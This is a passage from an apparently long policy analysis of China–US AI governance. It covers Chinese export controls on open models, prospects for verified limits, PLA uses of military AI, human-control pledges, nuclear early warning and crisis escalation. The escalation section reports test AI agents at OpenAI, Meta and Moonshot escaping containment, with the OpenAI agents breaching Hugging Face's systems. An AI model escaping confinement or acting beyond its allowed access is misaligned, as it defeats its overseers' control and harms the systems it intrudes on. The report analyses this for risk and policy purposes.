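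Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to close the models, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests, a laboratory demonstration of an AI-designed pathogen or a major accident would be more likely triggers. Even then, officials might require companies to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data instead of banning publication.

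Beijing's tolerance of open models so far has two quite different explanations. *Risk and reward*, an opinion column in DT Next, took the open release of Kimi K3 as a sign that Chinese leaders sincerely see AI as something like nuclear energy, a lower-risk technology to share, while Americans treat it like nuclear weapons. The column also considered a more cynical possibility. If AI turns out to be fairly safe, free Chinese models undercut American companies, and if someone causes a disaster with one, the public backlash may still hurt American companies most.

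#### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The draft was much milder than the measures described in a Reuters report that CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cited in July. According to Reuters, the Commerce Ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access, possibly including a bar on public release.

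A model would need an export licence if it took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten. ChinaTalk notes that the ranking could be for performance, usage, training efficiency or even safety. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, but four had reached the parameter threshold.

The exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters set out how the draft would treat different ways of taking AI abroad:

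| What the company does | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Offers a restricted model to foreigners through an app, website or API | No export licence needed |
| Publishes a restricted model's weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
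| Exports a prohibited technology, such as AI that generates and disguises malicious code | Ban |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry said the automatic licence lets companies export as soon as they report. But Colville found no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, and those for imported goods usually take ten working days. Officials could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release. Thorbecke similarly concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting the outflow continue while making clear that it can stop it.

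A temporary registration rule took effect immediately, and its first results were permissive. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-television social media account quoted in etnet's *DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal.

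Officials gave safety as one reason for the draft. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted analysts who spoke of stopping the outflow of core technologies. The draft's text supports both accounts. Size and rank measure a model's commercial value at least as well as its danger, so the licensing rules seem mainly to protect valuable property. The ban on malicious-code technology looks more like a safety rule, though it is unclear whether it would cover a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. Colville's summary of the AI items mentions no threshold for help with biological weapons.

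Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have already reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The reductions may not achieve much. Colville found that Moonshot's new model scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from its training.

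Alibaba's decision does not prove a safety policy, because the company sells cloud computing and can profit from keeping a model on its own servers. It has also closed a flagship before and then reopened the series. Z.ai and Moonshot have less infrastructure and depend more on openness to win users. If several companies like these stopped releasing their models openly at about the same time, a government order would be the likely explanation.

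The clearest test would come if a developer wanted to publish a model that Chinese evaluators had publicly rated as dangerous. If officials licensed it automatically, that would mean they had put openness ahead of other concerns. A refusal would show that Beijing limits what developers can publish, and the stated reason would help show whether officials feared misuse or the loss of an asset. China will most likely publish most of its models and hold back a few, since officials have already built the procedure for doing so.

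### Would China accept verified limits while it is behind?

China's record on nuclear weapons is discouraging. In 2020 it declined to join arms talks with the United States and Russia, saying its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. Kimmel thinks China is now racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from "behind", and sees this as a better guide to its AI policy than the treaties that safety advocates cite. Chinese leaders might see an AI agreement as a disguised attempt to contain them.

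Being behind also gives a country more to lose from inspection. A country with few missiles relies partly on hiding them from its enemy. A Chinese AI company has different secrets to protect, such as training methods that make up for its lack of chips. Inspectors who counted its chips might also find some obtained despite American export controls. China could therefore refuse inspection even if its leaders were very worried about AI.

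However, some limits would help the country that is behind. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Colville puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 10^26, or five times as many. Freezing each country's largest runs at today's level would keep China at a fifth of the American figure, but a common ceiling of 10^26 would let Chinese companies grow fivefold while OpenAI stayed where it is. A nuclear ceiling set at the American level would leave China similar room to build, though China would still have to let inspectors in.

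Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. If Salib is right about China's motive, China's response would depend heavily on the kind of limit proposed. Beijing might like a common ceiling because it could let China catch up, and Washington would probably reject it for that reason.

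Either limit would need checking. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also restrained, but that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. Some promises are nearly impossible to check. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets online for their companies' commercial advantage. Kimmel calls this agreement unenforceable because neither side would let the other judge its intentions. With a limit on computing operations, inspectors could at least count the operations. But they could miss a company that got much better results from the same amount of computing, which is what a country short of chips tries to do.

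Even Americans who favour talks expect little from them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, told Fox Business in May (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*) that talks were worthwhile but that results would be "a little bit limited", because the two countries still had to protect themselves from each other. Sacks also opposes strong federal regulation of AI and said the "real issue" was Chinese and other models, not what American labs do, so he has little reason to seek a deal that would bind American companies. In Kimmel's poll, people who had taken part in official talks with China gave only two of 12 possible topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software, neither of which would limit AI training.

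The United States could learn which obstacle matters most by making a modest offer. For example, it could propose that both countries declare every training run above 10^26 operations and let inspectors visit one data centre each. If Chinese negotiators argued about the threshold, asked for chips or demanded that the Americans go first, their main objection would be to staying behind in AI, and the two countries would have something to bargain over. If they refused inspectors at any threshold, secrecy would be the obstacle. Trump opposes slowing AI, so his government is unlikely to make such an offer soon.

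## How does the Chinese military treat the risks of AI?

Chinese officers and defence engineers have written openly about the risk that military AI could misread a battlefield, fail for reasons nobody can reconstruct, or stop obeying commands. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is still trying to buy military AI quickly. The Chinese government has said several times that people must keep control of weapons, but no public Chinese commitment clearly covers the software that would alert leaders to an attack.

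The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The ministries that regulate civilian AI do not command the PLA, so their rules and concerns are a poor guide to what it does.

### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese military doctrine divides modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization brought in tanks, ships and aircraft, informatization connected them with networks and data, and intelligentization (*zhinenghua*, 智能化) builds AI into weapons, command and planning. Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) quotes Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, who called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". In other words, China might pass the United States while the technology of war is changing, without first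 matching it ship for ship.

The PLA's procurement requests give a better idea of its approach in practice. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting.

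PLA doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by hitting its sensors, communications and command posts, so many of the requests are for tools to find and track targets. Units wanted software to track ships by combining data from different sensors, to recognise submarines from sonar, and to work out satellites' orbits. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system with a searchable library of material in at least ten languages.

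The PLA also wants AI to help commanders think. Several requests were for programs that would predict unrest or political tension from news and social media, and at least one was for help with planning responses to "major international and domestic events". Probasco and colleagues argue that if Chinese leaders came to rely on such programs, the United States would have to rethink how it signals its intentions to them.

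Most of the contracts were small, and many had deadlines of only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of prototyping, but they don't know which products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. A short deadline is reasonable for a prototype, but it would be worrying if units used the prototype in a crisis, because three months leaves little time to find out how a system fails.

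### Do civilian AI rules apply to the armed forces?

China's civilian AI rules almost certainly don't apply to the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) own systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China's main rules cover only services offered to the public, which excludes a targeting program. China's Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. The PLA may have internal rules on testing AI, but outsiders can't check them. The EU's AI Act also exempts military systems.

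The civilian rules can affect the PLA indirectly, because it buys from companies that must obey them. Some of the requests in the CSET collection are for DeepSeek models. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* lists Party content rules among the obstacles to military use of generative AI, because the models need a lot of data and some of it is off limits. When Colville asked Zhipu's model, its answer denied that Taiwan ever democratized. A model that gives such answers would be a bad guide to how Taiwanese voters would react to a blockade. Rules that protect political security could therefore make AI models less reliable for military advice.

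The PLA can partly get around this by retraining models or using foreign ones. Chinese military researchers have adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*, the researchers complained that Llama's training data was too general for military work and included too little Chinese. They treated these as engineering problems and began fixing them.

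### What Chinese defence writers fear

Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and studied 59 of them closely. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of those, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 mostly gave no affiliation.

Many of the writers worried about the data available to train models. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy added that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. If the opposing fleet in exercises always follows a script, a model trained on those exercises might mistake an unusual but harmless American manoeuvre for preparations to attack.

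Another common complaint was that AI systems are opaque. An officer who can't see why a program recommends a strike may ignore good advice or get used to accepting whatever it recommends. One article singled out nuclear command and early warning as areas where unexplainable algorithms would be dangerous.

Some writers feared losing control of the systems completely if they malfunctioned or if an enemy tampered with the data or took over the network. They warned that this could escalate a conflict. Testing offers only partial protection because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. The writers also thought China's testing standards were poor.

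Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that new technologies could make pre-emptive strikes more likely and escalation harder to control. They still generally favoured developing these technologies, because they saw AI as China's best chance of winning a future war. An earlier CSET study found a similar mix of views among Chinese experts, who believed the United States was ahead in military AI and feared unintended escalation.

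The sample probably makes the PLA look more worried than it is. Bresnick chose 59 of the 130 articles for closer study because they discussed obstacles. The searches paired AI with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which tend to find articles by people who already think about escalation. Some authors also had commercial interests. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, for example, complained about Chinese sensors and called for the state to fund companies that make better ones. On the other hand, criticising the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career, so the authors may have left out their worst fears.

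The collection of articles also ends in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, but more recent writing suggests that the concerns have lasted. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites Chinese articles from 2024 and 2025 that raise them again. In one, Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make leaders doubt those systems in an emergency.

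Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that combat at machine speed could move too fast for human commanders to follow, or could "seduce" them into escalating. At the strategic level, Qi thinks the problem is less who controls the nuclear button than that AI is built into many parts of a large system of people and machines. But Qi is a civilian academic, and recent evidence of what serving officers think is scarcer.

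### Distrust of machines and distrust of officers

The Party has good political reasons not to delegate the use of force to machines, because it insists on the army's obedience and an autonomous weapon might act without orders. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) describes nuclear command as "highly centralized", with units strictly following the Central Military Commission's orders. According to a 2024 American study cited by Saalman, those orders would probably go directly from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commanders.

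The PLA's preference for central control also affects how it communicates with the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Leaders who want this much control over what officers say are unlikely to want a drone to decide on its own when to fire a missile.

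However, leaders who distrust their officers also have a reason to want machine advice. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA distrusts its officers' judgement and sees decision-support software as a way to make up for their weaknesses. The procurement requests show that the PLA wants the software, though they are weaker evidence of why. China's lack of recent combat experience makes this explanation plausible. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that PLA writers also hope generative AI can build combat simulations for training.

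Both kinds of distrust are reasons to centralise command, using software that shows headquarters what is happening and helps it direct forces. They conflict when an officer doubts the software's output. Suppose a program on a Chinese frigate identifies an approaching aircraft as about to attack, and the captain doubts it. If the captain's superiors bought the program because they doubted captains, overruling it would take courage. The captain could follow the program and fire without breaking any official Chinese commitment to human control, because a human would still have made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations in this way.

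Central command also depends on communications that an enemy would try to cut. The writers in Bresnick's study complained that data links were slow and easy to jam, and that underwater drones could barely communicate. Some wanted better networks, while others wanted more autonomous machines that could operate without them. The central control the Party prefers is therefore hardest to maintain in a war at sea against the United States, the war the PLA most needs to prepare for. The PLA will probably keep tight control of its nuclear weapons and give drones more autonomy, especially underwater ones.

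### What China's commitments cover

China's positions on military AI come mainly from the Foreign Ministry, whose arms control department is responsible for the subject. The main requirement in the ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". The paper adds that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time", meaning that a person should be able to halt the weapon.

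The ministry did not define "relevant", so China can decide later which weapons it meant. A program that recommends targets is arguably not a weapon system. The promise about halting a weapon is only to make efforts, which can fail, so it is weaker than the promise about control. The paper is an appeal to all countries and sets out no procedure for the PLA.

In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), submitted to the UN that April, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs changed the wording a little. It kept human control of "relevant weapon systems", left out the clause about suspension, and proposed testing military AI according to its level of risk. The white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". That purpose fits the Party's dislike of delegation, but it does not cover a weapon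 carrying out an authorized order based on a false alarm.

#### Autonomous weapons and REAIM

China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons but defines the weapons it would ban narrowly. A July 2022 working paper (People's Republic of China, 2022) separates "unacceptable" systems, which countries should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It defines an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control for its entire task, can't be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features, a drone swarm that chose its own targets but had a recall command would not be banned. According to Saalman, China told the UN in 2024 that the prohibition would need a legal instrument.

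China has been less supportive of REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in the Netherlands. Saalman lists China among the countries that endorsed neither the 2023 Call to Action nor the 2024 Blueprint for Action, although press reports in 2023 counted it among the signatories of the Call to Action. The Blueprint stressed human control over nuclear use, and two months later Xi accepted the same principle in a statement with President Biden, so China probably objected to the forum or to other parts of the text.

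#### The nuclear sentence of November 2024

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement carries more weight than a Foreign Ministry paper because Xi commands the PLA. But they did not promise any particular action, and the statement covers only the decision itself, which is one step in a long process.

Before a leader decides, sensors have to detect something, analysts or software have to identify it, and staff have to estimate the damage and prepare options. The sentence allows AI to do all of that work. An AI system could report incoming missiles, estimate that Xi had eight minutes to decide, and recommend a response, as long as Xi gave the order. The sentence also doesn't mention conventional or cyber attacks on nuclear forces.

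Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. According to SIPRI (2025), just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control.

Saalman regards the 2025 white paper's return to "relevant weapon systems" as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. That may be reading too much into the phrase, because the Foreign Ministry had already gone back to it in April 2025, which suggests a standard formula more than a retreat. "Relevant" could also include nuclear weapons. China's next statement on nuclear weapons would be a better test of its position.

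#### The Shenzhen understanding

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be "involved" in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026).

This agreement covers far more than the 2024 sentence because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and the two governments could disagree about whether sinking a drone or jamming a satellite is a major action. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" and did not mention military decisions. If the PLA later let an AI system choose targets for a missile strike, American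 officials would have no agreed text to cite in protest.

### AI and nuclear early warning

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications and procedures leaders use to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Under its traditional posture, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, kept a small arsenal, and planned to retaliate after absorbing a strike, so its leaders did not have to decide within minutes.

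China's nuclear forces are now changing faster than its doctrine. The white paper repeats the promise of no first use and says that China keeps its forces at the minimum level it needs. But SIPRI's 2026 estimate is that China has about 620 warheads, with hundreds of missiles in three new silo fields (Defence Industry Europe, *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, 2026). Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026) reports that American intelligence believes China has filled about a third of the silos at its new missile bases.

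An enemy can find silos from space and target them, which gives China a reason to launch the missiles before incoming warheads land. The Pentagon calls this "early-warning counterstrike" and has reported for several years that China is moving towards it. The white paper doesn't announce such a policy, but it says China is improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". It also promises "striking only after being attacked", without saying whether a missile still in flight counts as an attack. China could therefore launch on warning and maintain that it had kept its promise.

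Launch on warning would make AI more useful to Chinese commanders, since they would have only minutes to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Some Chinese scholars expect AI to help. Saalman cites a 2022 article from Dalian Maritime University that expressed hope that AI would make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University made a similar case for better reconnaissance between countries that don't trust each other. But the report also expressed fear that AI would help the United States track China's mobile missile launchers. Chinese leaders would feel pressure to fire early if they merely doubted that enough launchers would survive, even if the United States couldn't destroy them all.

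Better warning systems could also make the remaining false alarms more dangerous. Suppose software cut false alarms from ten a year to one (these numbers are invented). Operators who see ten a year learn to doubt them, but after a few years with the new system, they might be more likely to believe the remaining one.

Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much of this software China has. Saalman found AI research by companies and institutes that work on nuclear weapons or missiles, including work since 2015 on recognising targets by combining data from several radars. But much of the survey describes how AI could improve a given weapon, and it doesn't establish that AI is part of China's nuclear warning system. Mennesson and Harjani point out in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025) that the United States is also opaque about AI's role in nuclear command.

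### How American policy compares

US nuclear policy covers more of the process than the Biden–Xi sentence does. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to include early warning and advice, but an operator who simply passes on what the software reports could still satisfy the policy. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, repeated the commitment in March 2025 while also telling the Senate that AI would speed up human decisions. As of February 2026, Saalman noted, the Trump administration had not published its own review or explicitly overturned the policy.

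China's wording on conventional weapons sounds stricter than the American wording. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not use the phrase "human control". Michael Horowitz, who helped draft it, argues that nobody can supervise every weapon continuously from launch to impact. But the directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. China has published no comparable instruction to the PLA. Qi describes China's approach as the more regulatory of the two, but the examples given are initiatives and position papers addressed to the world.

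| Text | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Early warning and advice to leaders | Conventional strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese position paper, 2021 | Covered only if nuclear weapons are "relevant" | Not mentioned | Human control of "relevant" weapons |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Covered only if nuclear weapons are "relevant" | Not covered by the sentence on control | Human control of "relevant" weapons |
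| Shenzhen understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | Human involvement, no autonomy | Unclear | Human involvement, no autonomy in "major" actions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop | A human in the loop for critical actions | Not covered |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Separate nuclear policy | Not covered | "Appropriate" human judgment |

The Chinese and US governments have never agreed on what "human control" means. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a shared definition, so that the two sides can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy, The Straits Times reported.

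A definition would be especially useful for weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, such as China's DF-26 missile. Saalman notes that AI could help the DF-26 hit moving ships. Software that picked out an American destroyer for a conventional DF-26 would fall outside the Biden–Xi sentence, but the Americans watching the launch would not know which warhead the missile carried.

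## How could different safety priorities turn an incident into a wider conflict?

The two governments could misread a missile launch, but an AI agent in the wrong network, a forged video or a collision between two drones could also start a confrontation that neither side planned. At least five mechanisms could turn such an incident into a wider conflict, and some do not depend on either country's views on AI safety.

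| What happens | Whose priorities it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| An AI system malfunctions and the victim takes it for an attack | Neither country's |
| A forged video of a Chinese leader spreads and Beijing treats it as a hostile act | Mostly China's |
| Both governments promise "human control" but give their weapons different amounts of freedom | Neither country's alone, since the trouble comes from the gap between them |
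| Each side believes the other skimps on testing, so both deploy early | Mostly America's |
| Someone else uses a Chinese open-weight model in an attack and Americans blame Beijing | China's, for publishing the model, and America's, for suspecting Beijing |

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely any of these are. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, quotes the American researcher Melanie Sisson, who found no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. At best, we can check how well the evidence supports each step.

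### An accident that looks like an attack

This mechanism has three premises:

1. AI agents sometimes attack computer systems that nobody told them to attack.
2. The victim may need days to find out who was responsible and whether anyone intended it.
3. Leaders who distrust the suspected country and feel they can't wait will act on the worst explanation.

AI agents can carry out attacks that nobody ordered. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped confinement and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI had never intended. Agents at Meta and Moonshot also broke out of containment, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026).

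The July incident also showed how slow attribution can be. Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. The company didn't know which model the agents ran on, or even whether it was an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were involved. The two companies then gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 29 July, eight days after its announcement, OpenAI (2026) was still working with outside advisers to confirm what its models had done.

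OpenAI and Hugging Face were cooperating, and they had records from both ends of the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he saw "no malicious intent". A Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent in its network would have fewer records and much less reason to assume the intrusion was unintentional. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, warns that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent, because malfunctions and deliberate attacks will be harder to tell apart.

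The evidence for the third premise comes from four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which players acted as the president's national security team. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond by preparing to preempt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. They recognised that they could hardly do both. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also made them favour more aggressive responses.

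Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and all of them played Americans. The designers also chose to emphasise loss of control. So the exercises are weak evidence of what a US president would do, and no evidence of what Xi would do. But they show how much can depend on attribution, since players made opposite plans in response to the same damage.

#### Earlier false alarms

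Leaders and officers have dealt with false alarms before. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked radars and satellites and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong, partly because a real first strike would have used far more than five. In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews.

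In each of these cases, a second sensor or a few more minutes were enough to show that there was no attack. An AI intrusion is harder to clear up because the agent really is in the network, and the doubt is about what its owner intended, which sensors can't detect.

A closer comparison is May 1999, when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Chinese officials rejected the American explanation that the bombing was a mistake. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards.

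The Belgrade bombing is also a good reason to doubt this mechanism. Three Chinese citizens died, the two governments failed to communicate, and China still didn't respond with force. The two countries have also hacked each other for decades without going to war over it. In peacetime, governments can usually wait for the facts, as Hugging Face did. These examples are less reassuring if the intrusion is into a system that leaders might need within minutes, during a standoff in which they already expect an attack.

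### What a warning would be worth

Suppose that, during a standoff over Taiwan, Chinese technicians find an American AI agent in the network that carries data from China's early-warning radars. The agent may have escaped from a test, or the United States may have planted it to blind the radars before a strike. Chinese leaders can't tell which, so they judge an accident and an attack equally likely. This case and its numbers are invented.

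Suppose also that the US government would send a warning, saying that the agent was there by mistake, after 80% of accidents. It would send the same message after 30% of attacks, because an attacker might lie to gain time. Out of 200 such intrusions, half of them accidents, we would get:

| | Accidents | Attacks | Probability of attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US sends a warning | 80 | 30 | 30 out of 110, or about 27% |
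| The US stays silent | 20 | 70 | 70 out of 90, or about 78% |

So a warning lowers the probability of attack from 50% to about 27%, and silence raises it to about 78%.

If the United States almost never sent warnings, Chinese leaders would learn almost nothing from silence. For example, if it sent them after 2% of accidents and 1% of attacks, silence would follow 98 of every 100 accidents and 99 of every 100 attacks. If accidents and attacks were equally common, an incident without a warning would still have about a 50% chance of being an attack.

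A working communication channel helps when the side responsible for an incident uses it, but it can do harm if that side stays silent, because the silence looks worse than it would without a channel.

Whether the channel does more good than harm depends on how sure leaders want to be before they retaliate. In this example, without the channel, leaders who would retaliate only if an attack was at least 70% likely would hold back after every accident, because they would never think an attack more than 50% likely. With the channel, they would mistakenly retaliate after the 20 accidents in 100 that brought no warning. More nervous leaders, who would retaliate at 40%, would do so after all 100 accidents without the channel and after only 20 with it.

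A government may also fail to warn anyone about an AI escape because its companies haven't noticed it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI didn't know what had happened until after the attack was contained. OpenAI, however, says its own team spotted the activity. Cybersecurity experts told Axios that AI labs had lacked the internal controls to detect such incidents in real time.

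In the example, suppose the US government learned of only half of the accidents in time to send a warning. It would then send warnings after 40% of accidents instead of 80%. If Chinese leaders knew this, the absence of a warning would raise their estimate of the probability of an attack to only about 54%. If they still expected warnings after 80% of accidents, they would wrongly estimate it at 78% after the 60 of every 100 accidents that brought no warning. So promising prompt warnings before companies can detect their own accidents could be dangerous.

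Some incidents would also fall between accident and attack. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. If an American AI agent strayed from its spying target into the radar network, warning China truthfully would mean admitting to the espionage. American officials might well prefer to say nothing and hope China didn't notice.

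China's officials tend to stay silent until the top leaders have settled on a response, and its defence officials didn't take an American call during the balloon crisis of February 2023. American officials who kept this in mind would infer little from a day of silence from Beijing.

Qi, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, would use a communication channel only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and would leave blame for later. A message might give the time window, the affected sector, signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain the agent. The victim could check some of this against its own records, which would make lying riskier. If attackers sent such a message after only 5% of attacks, receiving one would lower the probability that the incident was an attack to about 6%, while silence would raise it to about 83%.

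### A forged video of a leader

Any government would worry about a malfunctioning AI agent in a radar network, but the Chinese government would worry much more than most about a forged video that humiliates a leader.

Imagine a video that shows Xi collapsing at a meeting, posted on an American platform during a naval standoff. It could cause an escalation if all of the following happened:

- Chinese officials saw damage to Xi's standing as damage to the state.
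- The video spread faster than anyone could disprove it.
- Officials suspected the American government of making or promoting it.
- They responded with something that Americans would see as an attack, such as disabling the platform.

The first of these follows from putting political security first, as Chen Yixin did in his ranking of AI risks.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that a convincing video takes minutes to make, but forensic experts need days or weeks to verify one. When mistrust is high, people assume the worst about anything unclear, so within hours they may take an unverified video for an operation by the other government. Dong thinks it is politically almost impossible for a leader to ask an angry public to wait. Dong also observes that disinformation has barely come up in talks between the two countries,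 except as an accusation.

American priorities could make the incident worse. If Beijing asked Washington to take the video down, American officials would probably reply that the law doesn't let them. Because Chinese officials can have a video removed very quickly at home, they might take this reply as a refusal, or even as proof that Washington was behind the video.

However, the Party has a good alternative to retaliation, which is to censor the video at home and otherwise ignore it. In September 2022 a false rumour that a coup had removed Xi spread widely on foreign social media. Beijing didn't treat it as an attack, and Xi appeared on state television a few days later. Retaliation would also draw attention to a video the Party wants to suppress.

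This objection is convincing for videos that only embarrass a leader. It is less convincing for a video aimed at the armed forces, such as one that seemed to show senior generals turning against Xi. The leadership could hardly ignore that during a standoff, because it would need to be sure that the armed forces would still obey its orders. A forged order to open fire would be dangerous in any country, whatever its priorities. Dong suggests using the existing crisis channels to gain a few hours for checking before either government responds.

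### Two meanings of "human control"

Both governments endorse human control of military AI but have not agreed on what it means, and their accounts of the September 2026 summit differ. China's account affirmed human control, while the passage Lonergan quotes from the American account mentions only an exchange of views and a channel for incidents.

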